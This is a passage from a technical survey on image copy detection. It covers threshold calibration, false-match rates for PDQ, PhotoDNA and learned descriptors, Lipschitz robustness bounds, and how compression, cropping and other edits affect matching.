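The detection rates are averages over 35 equally weighted edits, including some that almost every method fails on, so they don't predict how many copies a platform would miss in ordinary traffic. But they show how much the threshold changes the comparison. With the strict threshold, PDQ loses only 8 points and OpenCLIP loses 51, which puts PDQ ahead. SSCD ranks images slightly better than the ISC21 winner but detects slightly fewer copies.

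Tightening the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ lowers detection by 1.5 points for SSCD and 4.1 points for DINOv2-S. Extrapolating to 10⁻⁹ is unreliable because a threshold that strict depends entirely on the closest unrelated pairs in a collection, which are often a different kind of pair from the rest.

### Codes too short for any threshold

Several of the hashes detected nothing at a permitted false-positive rate of 10⁻⁷. The distance between two binary codes is a whole number of bits, so the strictest threshold is zero, which accepts only identical codes. If unrelated images share a code more often than the permitted rate, no threshold can meet that rate.

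In the benchmark, the 64-bit pHash and the 64-bit version of ISCC, an open standard for content codes, would both need a threshold below zero to bring p down to 10⁻⁸. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated images would agree on all 64 with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and a threshold of 10 bits would still keep p just below 10⁻⁸. That model is too optimistic here, as it was for PDQ. Catalogue photographs tend to show one object in the middle of a plain background, so a code that records only the coarse pattern of light and dark can easily be the same for a kettle and a handbag.

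At a pair-level rate of 10⁻⁷, pHash does have a usable threshold and detects 37.3% of copies, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to 38%. Some of the resampled calibration sets evidently contained a few more identical codes, which left no usable threshold. A short code also offers few thresholds to choose from. pHash has the same detection rate at a query-level rate of 1%, probably because both targets give the same threshold in whole bits. PDQ, which has 256 bits, does not have these problems at these rates.

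### Near-copies in the registry

When Kazempourradi and colleagues left the near-copies in, SSCD's detection rate fell from 71.2% to 21.7%, and the other methods' rates were close to that (last column of the table). The descriptors still ranked the right original first about as often as before, so the whole drop comes from the threshold.

Sellers reuse designs, so the same artwork appears on cases for different phones, and the same ring appears with different stones. The benchmark treats these as different products and counts a match between them as false. Of the 2,000 unregistered photographs, 486 (24%) had been removed as near-copies. If they stay in and only 1% of unregistered queries may match anything, the threshold has to reject nearly all of these near-copies. It then has to be smaller than the distance between two phone cases with the same picture, so it also rejects most edited copies,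 which are further than that from their originals.

The rule for removing near-copies also affects the ranking. In the main analysis, a pair counted as a near-copy if it met any one of three thresholds: a PDQ distance of 16 bits or less, an SSCD cosine similarity of at least 0.80, or a DINOv2-B cosine similarity of at least 0.95. When a pair had to meet at least two, SSCD's detection rate dropped to 51.2%, below DINOv2-B's 53.7%, while the ISC21 winner's was still 66.5%. The main rule probably inflates the results of PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2-B, which are all tested in the benchmark, because it removes the pairs that each would have confused most badly. The ISC21 winner was not used in the rule, so its lead is more convincing than the order of the methods behind it.

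Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters less than whether the registry groups the variants of one design under a single entry. An operator has to decide what counts as the same image before calibrating, because a threshold that rejects matches the operator wants reduces detection without any benefit.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tried to reduce false matches by checking each candidate more closely with two standard tools, SIFT and RANSAC. SIFT finds distinctive points in an image, such as corners, and describes the area around each one. RANSAC then searches for a single geometric transformation that maps many of the points in one image onto the corresponding points in the other. The points that fit this transformation are called inliers, and the system accepts a match only if there are at least k of them.

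Combining a looser descriptor threshold with a geometric check reduced detection. The looser threshold was meant to let through more real copies, and the check was meant to remove the extra false matches. Starting from DINOv2-S with a loose threshold of 10⁻⁴, the check had to require at least 266 inliers to bring false matches in the calibration half back to their earlier level. Few edited copies have that many, so detection fell to 26.8%, compared with 61.2% for the descriptor alone. Most of the false matches were near-copies, such as two phone cases with the same artwork, which line up point for point. A geometric check can't reliably reject such pairs because it tests for shared content, which they have.

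Requiring a stricter 12 inliers did make the check reduce false matches. DINOv2-S's false matches fell from 180 to 104 among 26,820 unregistered queries, and its detection rate fell only slightly, to 60.4%. PDQ's false matches fell from 267 to 134. The check may work better in a registry where false matches come from different scenes that look alike, since their points shouldn't line up.

### Thresholds set from ordinary changes alone

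Some developers set the threshold by measuring how far ordinary changes to an image move its descriptor, then adding a small margin. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, do this for a provenance service that uses a watermark to find an image's manifest. Since an attacker can copy a watermark onto another picture, the service also checks that the image's descriptor is close to the one stored with the manifest. A zero-knowledge proof lets the service show that the distance is below the threshold without revealing the stored descriptor.

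Awan and Collomosse took 1,000 photographs and applied five mild changes to each: two levels of JPEG compression, a 5% crop, and small increases in brightness and contrast. They set each descriptor's threshold at 1.2 times the largest distance that any of these changes produced. Every mild change therefore passes by construction, but nothing in the rule limits false matches. When they transplanted watermarks between photographs to make 2,000 false pairs, the results varied enormously:

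| Descriptor | False pairs rejected |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained only to classify photographs | 20.9% |
| SimProv, trained to recognise the same photograph | 73.6% |
| DINO | 99.7% |
| SSCD | 100% |

With ResNet-18, the same procedure produced a check that accepts four out of five false pairs. The threshold also depends on the single most extreme pair in the test, so adding one unusual photograph or one harsher crop would raise both the threshold and the false-match rate.

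SSCD's perfect score is good evidence for this use, where the watermark has already picked out one reference and N is 1, but much weaker evidence for searching a registry. Even if the 2,000 pairs were independent, a perfect score would only show that p is below about 0.15%. At 0.15%, a query against ten million references would produce 15,000 false matches.

### PhotoDNA in normal use

Companies have used PhotoDNA for more than a decade, but Microsoft has published neither its full algorithm nor an official match threshold. Steinebach (2024) tested it under normal conditions, without attackers, in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. As far as outsiders can tell, PhotoDNA shrinks an image to 26 × 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping blocks, and records four numbers for each block that describe how brightness rises and falls across it. This gives a list of 144 numbers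 between 0 and 255, and users usually compare two images' lists by ℓ2 distance.

Steinebach's first test used 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, each 400 pixels on its longest side. For each threshold, the table gives the share of altered copies that still match and the share of photographs that falsely match another one.

| Threshold | JPEG quality 30 | 9 rows and columns removed | 19 rows and columns removed | False match |
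|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 97.2% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

Compression barely affects PhotoDNA, but trimming a thin strip from two sides of a small picture can make it miss a match. Steinebach compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with a collection of 160,000. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next closest pair, at 221, came from one series of shots. He suggests a threshold between 150 and 175 as a good compromise, and warns that large deployments may need a lower one.

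The warning is justified. The second test found no false matches below 221 in about 96 million comparisons, which shows at best that p is under about 3 × 10⁻⁸. At that upper limit, a registry of 300,000 images, one of the figures Steinebach quotes for Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, would still produce nearly one false match per hundred uploads.

A much larger test found false matches in the suggested range. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared 202,599 unmodified photographs of celebrity faces with each other, about 20.5 billion pairs. One pair of clearly different pictures fell within a threshold of 150, and 32 pairs fell within 175. This puts p at roughly 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, although the first figure rests on a single pair. With ten million references, the stricter threshold would wrongly match about one upload in 2,000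 and the looser one about one in 64, if all the pictures were faces like these. The researchers found no false matches in a collection of photographs without people, so a rate measured on landscapes or products would be too low for a registry of photographs of people.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also report that PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of near-duplicates at a threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175, which they say contradicts Steinebach's finding that about 99% of copies match. But Steinebach counted recompressed and resized versions of one file, whereas Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also counted pictures with different filters and separate shots in a very similar pose. A copy detector does not need to match separate shots, so the false matches they report are stronger evidence against Steinebach's range than the misses.

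### Error figures from deployed systems

The official false-positive rates for PhotoDNA are very low but hard to interpret. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, a 2023 European Commission report put the rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. They trace this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, but found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. Steinebach quotes a lower figure, less than 1 in a trillion, from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and doubts that it comes from testing alone.

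The 50 billion could refer to pairs of images or to uploads, and the expected number of false matches depends on which. If it refers to pairs, the rate is not far from the 1 in 20.5 billion that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's face test gives at a threshold of 150. A platform that compares a billion uploads a day with 300,000 references would have about 6,000 false matches a day at that 1 in 50 billion rate. If it refers to uploads, the same platform would have one false match every 50 days.

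Data from live services could settle this, and EU law requires some of it. Regulation 2021/1232 temporarily lets message and email providers scan for child sexual abuse material, on condition that they report their errors. EU lawmakers have renewed the permission until 2028, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives these figures for the large providers:

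| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | a flagged item that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | an item restored after the user appealed |
| Microsoft | none | none | too little data, according to Microsoft |

These figures are not enough to set or check a threshold. They are shares of the items a system flagged, whereas a false-match rate is a share of the unrelated images it examined. Google and Meta don't say how many items they scanned, and the report gives no registry sizes or thresholds. Microsoft says it scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified about 32,000 as abuse material, but it gives no error rate.

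The reported errors are also ambiguous. Meta's count leaves out users who never appealed. Google's figure covers only hash matching, but an item that reviewers reject may be an accurate match to an image that somebody wrongly added to the registry. Providers also use exact file hashes such as MD5 alongside PhotoDNA and report one combined figure, so the exact matches, which are almost never wrong, can make the perceptual matches look more accurate than they are. The European Commission introduced a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the providers did not use it for this report, arguing that it arrived too late in the reporting period.

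## Why small changes should not move the distance much, and how to state that as a requirement

A match threshold is only useful if a copy still counts as a match after invisible changes to the image. Suppose re-saving the bicycle photograph raises its distance to the original from 0.05 to 0.35. A threshold of 0.30 then excludes the new copy, however carefully the operator calibrated it. The distance should stay nearly constant for four separate reasons, which don't all require the same guarantee.

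One reason is that a perceptual distance should, by definition, be close to zero when people can't tell an image from its altered version. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) show in *LipSim* that this can fail badly. They altered photographs imperceptibly, measured the DreamSim distance between each original and its altered version, and then looked for another picture at the same distance from the original. The pictures they found were plainly of something else, so the distance is wrong whether or not any system applies a threshold to it.

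Thresholds are also a practical problem because a small shift in distance can reverse a decision. Sun and colleagues define evasion as a case where the original query matches its reference but the perturbed query does not. Whether a shift does harm depends on the original distance. With a threshold of 0.30, a copy at 0.05 still matches after an increase of 0.02, but the system misses a copy that started at 0.29.

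Small changes can alter rankings even when the system uses no threshold. If the two closest references lie at 0.10 and 0.11, a shift of little more than 0.01 in one of those distances is enough to swap them. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about retrieval in general, that changing a few pixels can alter what a query returns when relevant and irrelevant items are barely separated. In image search, the user sees two neighbours in a different order, but a provenance service that displays the history of the top result would show the wrong author.

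Finally, some people gain from causing errors. Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) describes copies of debunked pictures that had a few pixels cropped or a filter added, sometimes by accident and sometimes to avoid detection. Sellers of banned face masks also altered the pictures in their advertisements to get past automatic screening. Other people might want to force a false match, for example to get a rival's lawful photograph blocked or to link a doctored picture to a trusted photographer's record.

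Most operators can tolerate a system that accidentally misses one recompressed copy in a thousand. But someone trying to evade the system will search for a change that works, so a low average shift gives little protection. The guarantee has to cover every change up to a stated size.

### A bound on how far the distance can move

A descriptor function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − y‖₂

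for every pair of images x and y. With L = 1, the descriptor never moves further than the image does. Ghazanfari and colleagues prove that if f is 1-Lipschitz, every descriptor has length 1, and d is cosine distance, then for any query x, reference r and perturbation δ,

|d(x, r) − d(x + δ, r)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The proof takes five lines:

1. Because the descriptors have length 1, d(x, r) = 1 − f(x)·f(r), and likewise for x + δ.
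2. Subtracting one distance from the other cancels the 1s, so |d(x, r) − d(x + δ, r)| = |f(x + δ)·f(r) − f(x)·f(r)|.
3. Both products contain f(r), so this equals |(f(x + δ) − f(x))·f(r)|.
4. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so this is at most ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ‖f(r)‖₂.
5. The length of f(r) is 1, and f is 1-Lipschitz, so this is at most ‖δ‖₂.

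A perturbation of length 0.1 therefore can't change the distance by more than 0.1, regardless of its direction or how much the attacker knows about the network. For an L-Lipschitz function and a perturbation δ, the limit is L‖δ‖₂.

The reference stays fixed, which suits most registries because an uploader controls the query but not the stored image. If someone could also change the reference by ε, applying the bound twice would limit the change in distance to ‖δ‖₂ + ‖ε‖₂.

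Most networks have some finite L over the range of possible images, but finding it takes a lot of computation, and a large L makes the bound useless. Developers who want the guarantee usually build a network whose layers keep L at 1, as a later section explains. L also depends on the scale of the pixel values. A network that is 1-Lipschitz for values from 0 to 1 is 1/255-Lipschitz for the same values written from 0 to 255. All lengths below use the 0 to 1 scale.

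### How long a perturbation must be to change a match

Suppose a copy lies at distance d₀ from its reference and the match threshold is τ. To evade detection, a perturbation must raise the distance above τ, which by the bound requires a length greater than τ − d₀. With illustrative values of τ = 0.30 and d₀ = 0.05, the length must exceed 0.25.

A better answer comes from the straight-line distance between descriptors. For descriptors of length 1, ‖f(x) − f(r)‖₂ = √(2d(x, r)), as noted earlier. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

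√(2d(x + δ, r)) ≤ √(2d₀) + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ √(2d₀) + ‖δ‖₂.

For the query to evade, the left side has to exceed √(2τ). No perturbation shorter than

√(2τ) − √(2d₀)

can do that. With the same illustrative numbers, this is √0.60 − √0.10, or about 0.46, nearly twice the earlier figure.

The gain comes from how slowly cosine distance rises near zero. If a descriptor starts out identical to its reference and moves 0.1 away, the cosine distance rises by only 0.1²/2 = 0.005, whereas the plain bound allows for a rise of 0.1. For an exact copy and a threshold of 0.30, this raises the radius from 0.30 to 0.77.

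The same reasoning applies to forced matches. A perturbation that brings an unrelated image from d₀ down to τ must have a length of at least √(2d₀) − √(2τ). For an image at 0.40 from the chosen reference and a threshold of 0.30, that is about 0.12. At larger distances, the plain bound can be stronger. For an image at 0.90 and the same threshold, the plain bound gives a minimum length of 0.60, while the square-root bound gives 0.57. Both bounds always hold, so an operator can use whichever is larger.

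These figures describe the protection for one particular reference. Someone willing to match any entry in the registry can choose the closest one, which among ten million references may be only just beyond the threshold.

The radius also depends on the threshold. If τ has to fall from 0.30 to 0.10 to keep false matches rare in a large registry, the copy at 0.05 is safe only against perturbations shorter than 0.13. A radius calculated at a threshold too high for the operator to use is therefore not useful, and it can make a metric look more stable than it is.

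### How long a perturbation must be to change the first result

For a ranking, let r₁ be the closest reference, at distance d₁, and r₂ another, at distance d₂. One could apply the plain bound to each distance separately. Each can move by ‖δ‖₂, so the gap could close once ‖δ‖₂ reaches (d₂ − d₁)/2. But the two distances depend on the same query descriptor and can't move independently. After the perturbation, the gap is

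d(x + δ, r₂) − d(x + δ, r₁) = f(x + δ)·(f(r₁) − f(r₂)).

Before it, the gap was f(x)·(f(r₁) − f(r₂)) = d₂ − d₁. The difference between the two is (f(x + δ) − f(x))·(f(r₁) − f(r₂)), and its size is at most ‖δ‖₂ ‖f(r₁) − f(r₂)‖₂. So r₁ stays ahead of r₂ as long as

‖δ‖₂ < (d₂ − d₁)/‖f(r₁) − f(r₂)‖₂.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that d₁ is 0.10, d₂ is 0.25 and the two reference descriptors are 0.6 apart. The radius is then (0.25 − 0.10)/0.6 = 0.25, whereas treating the distances separately would have given 0.075. Ghazanfari and colleagues derive this result for the 2AFC test, but the algebra is the same for any two search results.

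For r₁ to stay first in the whole registry, the condition has to hold against every other reference, so the overall radius is the smallest of the radii for those references. If the registry contains two phone cases with the same artwork, that radius is probably close to zero. Grouping such variants under one entry helps here, as it did with false matches.

Bangachev and colleagues turn this into a requirement for an entire collection. Their encoder has margin m if, for some cut-off, every relevant item's cosine similarity to the query is at least m above the cut-off and every irrelevant item's is at least m below. They prove that if the encoder is L-Lipschitz, no query perturbation shorter than m/L can cause a retrieval error. The largest possible margin depends on the task. In the hardest case they study, where every group of k items is the correct answer to some query, it shrinks in proportion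 to 1/√k. Going from 4 correct answers per query to 400 cuts it to a tenth, however many dimensions the descriptors have. This favours copy detection, where a query usually has one correct reference, over open-ended visual search.

### How these lengths compare with real changes

An ℓ2 radius of 0.46 is smaller than a change of one grey level (1/255) in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image. Such an image has n = 150,528 values, and √n is about 388, so a root-mean-square change of s per value has an ℓ2 length of about 388s. Changing every value by one grey level therefore gives a length of 388/255, or about 1.5.

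Engineers often describe compression by its PSNR in decibels, where higher numbers mean smaller changes. For values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(‖δ‖₂²/n), so ‖δ‖₂ = √n × 10^(−PSNR/20).

At 35 dB, this gives 388 × 0.0178, or about 6.9. The table lists several other changes.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| One value changes by one grey level | 0.004 |
| Rounding every value to the nearest grey level | about 0.44 |
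| Every value changes by one grey level | 1.5 |
| One pixel changes from black to white | 1.7 |
| Compression at 40 dB | 3.9 |
| Compression at 35 dB | 6.9 |
| Compression at 30 dB | 12.3 |

The radius of 0.46 barely covers rounding, and changing a single pixel from black to white goes well outside it. For compression at 35 dB, the plain bound on the change in cosine distance is 6.9, which is uninformative because cosine distance never exceeds 2.

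A compressed image may still match, because the bound covers the worst perturbation of a given length, and compression is one particular kind that may hardly move the descriptor. Its actual effect has to be measured. For the same change per pixel, the ℓ2 length also grows with the number of pixels. Changing every value by one grey level in a 448 × 448 image gives a length of about 3.0, so an ℓ2 perturbation budget has to specify the image size.

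Small crops, shifts and rotations usually produce changes with an even larger ℓ2 norm. If horizontally neighbouring values in a photograph differ by 0.05 (root mean square), shifting the picture sideways by one pixel produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 19, although nobody would notice it. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include such changes would be too large to be useful, so they need a separate requirement.

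Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe these changes by three numbers: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle. They tried 775 combinations on each image, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 24 pixels in a 299-pixel image, and kept the most damaging one. The accuracy of a standard classifier on ImageNet photographs fell from 76% to 31%. They also found that making a classifier robust to pixel perturbations doesn't make it robust to rotations and shifts. Although they tested only classifiers, the method is easy to apply to perceptual distances. The requirement can state the permitted range of shifts and angles, and a grid search over that range can test it. A fairly thorough search is practical because there are only three numbers to vary.

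*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) considers a similar measure for descriptors. The measure is the smallest cosine similarity between the descriptors of any two versions of an image made with permitted settings of one change, such as JPEG quality. The paper's objection is that a model whose descriptors scatter evenly in all directions doesn't get the worst possible score. This hardly matters for copy detection, since a match would fail long before the descriptors scattered that widely.

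### Stability without separation is worthless

The easiest way to satisfy the distance bound is to give every image the same descriptor. The distance between any two images is then zero, no perturbation can change it, and every query matches every reference.

A metric can look far more stable without being any better at keeping copies matched. Suppose a developer adds the same very long vector to every descriptor and rescales the results to length 1. All the descriptors now point in nearly the same direction, and perturbations hardly move them. But the distances between unrelated images have shrunk as well, so the match threshold has to shrink with them.

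A stability requirement therefore also needs a separation requirement. The cap on the false-match rate used to set the threshold can serve as one. In the example above, 0.46 is a good result only if a threshold of 0.30 excludes nearly all unrelated images.

### Small changes that matter

Some small changes alter the meaning of an image, and the case for stability does not cover them. In an example from Facebook, one image makes a false claim about the coronavirus, a second is a screenshot of the first, and a third looks almost the same but has a banner without the false claim. The system should match the screenshot but reject the third image, which would otherwise wrongly receive a misinformation warning. According to Engadget, Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, said at the time that the system had to treat as identical what a person sees as the same thing, without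 acting on images that look similar but are "qualitatively different". Later that year, Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) described an added check that reads the text in an image before confirming a match.

In *OSCAR-Net*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2021) work on hashes that link a picture to its trusted source. They want a changed gaze, a swapped face or an inserted object to produce a clearly different hash, so that a doctored picture can't gain credibility from the original. They found that existing perceptual hashes often react to noise or padding but miss the manipulation. Their network picks out the objects in a picture and describes each one and its position relative to the others. In training, they pull each image towards compressed, resized and padded versions of itself and push it away from versions that people had manipulated in Photoshop.

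*ARIA* (2022) examines a system that divides the work differently, using a fingerprint to find the closest original, in some cases even after an editorial change. A separate comparison model sorts the pair into one of three groups: the same image with harmless changes, the same image with editorial changes, or different images. It also marks where the editorial changes are. For provenance, this seems more useful than a plain rejection because the viewer can see the original and how someone changed it. But the comparison model must then be stable too, because an attacker can try to make it classify an edited image as unedited.

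*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) showed experimentally that training a classifier to ignore small perturbations can make it ignore changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) follows that work and argues that this problem is fundamental rather than confined to a few awkward cases. Its argument concerns classifiers but applies directly to copy detection.

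When a meaningful change is smaller than a harmless one, no limit on size can require a system to ignore the harmless change without also requiring it to ignore the meaningful one. Suppose an editor changes the gaze in a portrait by altering 20 pixels by half the full range in all three colours. That change has a length of √60 × 0.5, or about 3.9, while harmless compression at 35 dB has a length of 6.9. A system that ignores every change up to 6.9 must ignore the new gaze. A limit low enough to exclude the new gaze also excludes the compression, so the system may fail on the compressed image.

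Let ε* be the length of the shortest change that alters what people see. The conflict arises whenever some harmless change is longer than ε*. Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which a perturbation of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and they describe random noise of the same length as imperceptible.

To avoid the conflict, a better measure of length would have to put every image with the same meaning closer to the original than any image with a different meaning. With such a measure, one could classify any image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing the measure is therefore as hard as solving the whole classification task.

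They tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They altered digits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 so that people would read them as different digits, then asked 40 people to label the results. An automatic method changed the majority reading for 37 of 100 digits, and editing by hand changed it for 44 of 50. One classifier was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any perturbation of that size. Its labels matched people's on 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it assumed that no perturbation within the budget would change the correct label, which was false for many digits.

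A budget of 0.4 lets every pixel value change by 102 grey levels, far more than the 4 levels common in tests on photographs. The illustrative ℓ2 radius of 0.46 is smaller than the distance created by turning one black pixel white, so hardly any meaningful edit would fit inside it. With a radius this small, a metric can meet the guarantee and still respond to an altered word or face.

A metric that is only required to be stable under small changes might still ignore larger, meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that even classifiers trained against perturbations below 0.1 were worse than ordinary ones at detecting larger changes that people noticed. A developer therefore has to test meaningful edits directly.

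### Letting the budget follow what people see

One reply to the argument is to keep the demand for stability and give up on measuring every change by its length alone. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a perturbation safe if it preserves an image's true label and unsafe if it changes it. They agree that demanding more stability than necessary causes errors. Their alternative measures how far a perturbation goes in an unsafe direction:

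threat(x, δ) = maxᵤ max(δ·u, 0)/g(x, u).

Here u is a unit vector pointing from x towards images with a different label, and g(x, u) is the distance from x along u at which the label changes. In practice, the directions are estimated from training images of other classes. A perturbation that goes straight to the point where the label changes has a threat of at least 1.

This measure distinguishes inserting the pineapple from adding random noise. Inserting the pineapple moves the image a distance of 19, all of it in an unsafe direction. Random noise of the same length is spread over all 150,528 values, so it typically moves the image only about 19/√150,528, or 0.05, in any one fixed direction. In tests on ImageNet, the measure distinguished safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim did.

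Defining small changes with DreamSim itself would make the budget simpler but dependent on a distance that attackers can manipulate. Muthukumar and colleagues point out this problem for neural metrics in general. Their own measure avoids it but requires labelled examples. Class labels don't help in copy detection, because two different photographs of a bicycle share a class. A developer would need pairs of originals and meaningful edits, like the Photoshop collection that Nguyen and colleagues used, and the measure would cover only the kinds of edit in those pairs.

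In the meantime, an operator can write separate requirements for the different kinds of change. For a copy detector that should reject doctored pictures, they might look like this, with numbers that are again only illustrations:

- At most one in 10⁸ comparisons between unrelated images produces a match. This sets the threshold.
- For at least 90% of unedited copies, no perturbation of the query with an ℓ2 length below 0.3 can cause a miss, at 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1.
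- At least 95% of copies still match at every JPEG quality above 50, and at the worst combination of a 5% shift and a 5° rotation.
- At least 95% of copies with an altered face or caption either fail to match or go to a reviewer as edited.

All four requirements have to hold at the same threshold. Loosening the threshold makes the second and third easier to meet and the first and fourth harder. A developer who reports each result at its own best threshold therefore has not shown that any single system meets all four.

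## Testing ordinary changes: compression, cropping, overlays and different hardware

Since the bounds in the previous section don't usefully cover ordinary changes such as compression, an operator has to measure their effect. A sound test follows five rules:

1. List every change that images are likely to go through before they reach the service.
2. Apply each change at several strengths.
3. Keep the match threshold fixed at the value set from unrelated images.
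4. Count each source image once, however many edited copies it has.
5. Report the result for each edit, including the worst, as well as the average.

Tests should include the changes that software makes automatically, such as compression and rounding, as *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's image watermark, recommends. The paper also argues for an exhaustive list of changes, because researchers still can't predict well how a network will behave under one change from how it behaves under another. Two of the 35 edits in the image benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues apply several changes in sequence. One imitates a social media upload (shrinking, JPEG compression and a slight crop), and the other imitates a photograph of a picture.

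Testing each change at several strengths matters because some methods fail suddenly. In *A-Tag* (2026), a file-tagging scheme with a fixed 30-bit threshold, brightness changes lower the match score gradually from the mildest setting, while cropping does little at first and then lowers it sharply. Even a very small crop can cause a large drop. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports a test of perceptual hashes on 883 CT scans. Trimming two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) from each side left only 8.7% of the scans detectable as duplicates, compared with 96.2% after clipping the range of intensities.

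Counting edited copies of the same photograph as separate observations makes results look more precise than they are. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 72,000 queries from 2,000 photographs. If all 36 versions of a photograph succeeded or failed together, the standard error of a 50% detection rate would be 1.1 percentage points. Treating the queries as independent would give a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points.

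An average also depends on which edits are tested. PDQ ranks the right original first 57.9% of the time on average, but this combines edits on which it nearly always succeeds with others on which it always fails. Adding ten more easy edits would raise the average to 67%.

Chen and colleagues broke several of these rules when they tested the robustness of their detector of memorised images. They applied ten changes, including noise, blur, flips and a 30° rotation, to one generated image and compared each result with one reference. The unaltered image scored 0.974. Seven of the ten altered versions scored below 0.938, their threshold for a copy, yet they describe the similarity as stable. Covering a tenth of the image lowered the score to 0.748, which is less than the four runners-up in a search scored in another of their examples (0.850 to 0.878).

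Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a second pair, which scored 1.000 before any change. They conclude that the pair was still identified as a copy after every change because all the scores stayed above 0.85, but three of the ten altered versions fell below the threshold. Even if the pair had passed, a single pair could show very little about reliability. If a change prevented 95% of copies from being detected, a randomly chosen copy would still be detected one time in twenty.

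### How far edits move a hash

*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* reports an earlier and much larger test, which used 250,000 Flickr photographs and seven altered versions of each. The table gives the average share of bits that differ between a photograph and its altered version. NeuralHash is a 96-bit hash that Apple developed with machine learning.

| Change | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
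|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 30 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Enlargement to 150% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Windows thumbnail | 7.2% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Visible logo in a corner | 10.3% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| 5% cropped from each side | 32.6% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| 30-pixel black border | 39.5% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 49.0% | 28.2% |
| *Unrelated photographs* | *50.0%* | *49.0%* | *49.7%* |

Compression changes less than 1% of the bits in a PDQ hash on average, but in the worst case it changed 44.5% of a photograph's bits, nearly as many as differ between unrelated pictures. That photograph may have been almost blank, since noise determines the bits of such images.

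The study also shows that applying the same edit to unrelated images can make their hashes more similar. With Blockhash, which compares the brightness of blocks, the hashes of two unrelated photographs differ in 49% of their bits on average. When both photographs have the same black border, the hashes differ in only 33%, while those of a bordered copy and its original differ in 28%. A threshold loose enough to match bordered copies to their originals would therefore produce many false matches among bordered pictures.

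The study reports distances but doesn't fix a false-match rate, so its results don't show how many copies each hash would detect in service. One of its two authors later helped build an open-source framework for running such evaluations, described in *PHASER* (McKeown, Aaby and Steyven, 2024). *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) then examined how local changes to an image affect its hash. McKeown points out that a plain count of differing bits ignores where they are and whether they cluster.

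Loosening the distance threshold is a poor way to catch edits that change many bits of a hash. When Aubin and colleagues grouped images by pHash, those within 4 bits of each other, out of 64, were still re-encoded copies with slight differences in resolution or colour. At larger distances, the groups began to include unrelated pictures with a similar layout.

### Results by type of edit

Kazempourradi and colleagues report how often the correct original ranks first after each edit, before applying any threshold. Nearly all the methods, both hashes and learned descriptors, rank it first almost every time after compression, rescaling and changes in brightness or colour.

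The methods differ widely in how well they handle cropping. A centred crop that keeps 70% of each side retains about half of the picture's area. After this crop, SSCD ranks the right original first 98% of the time and DINOv2-S 91%, compared with 12% for the ISCC code and 0% for PDQ.

PDQ fails on cropped images because its wave patterns span the whole picture. Pattern u has u half-waves across the width. A crop to 70% of the width leaves 0.7u of them, which PDQ then stretches over the full width. Detail that contributed to coefficient 10 now contributes mostly to coefficient 7, so comparing the two hashes pairs the wrong coefficients. SSCD and DINOv2 handle crops better because both were trained on them.

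The way a system prepares its input can distort a cropping test. Some pipelines keep only the centre of an image before passing it to the network, so a crop that removes only the edges may remove nothing that would have reached the network. Kazempourradi and colleagues avoided this by squeezing the whole image into the square input.

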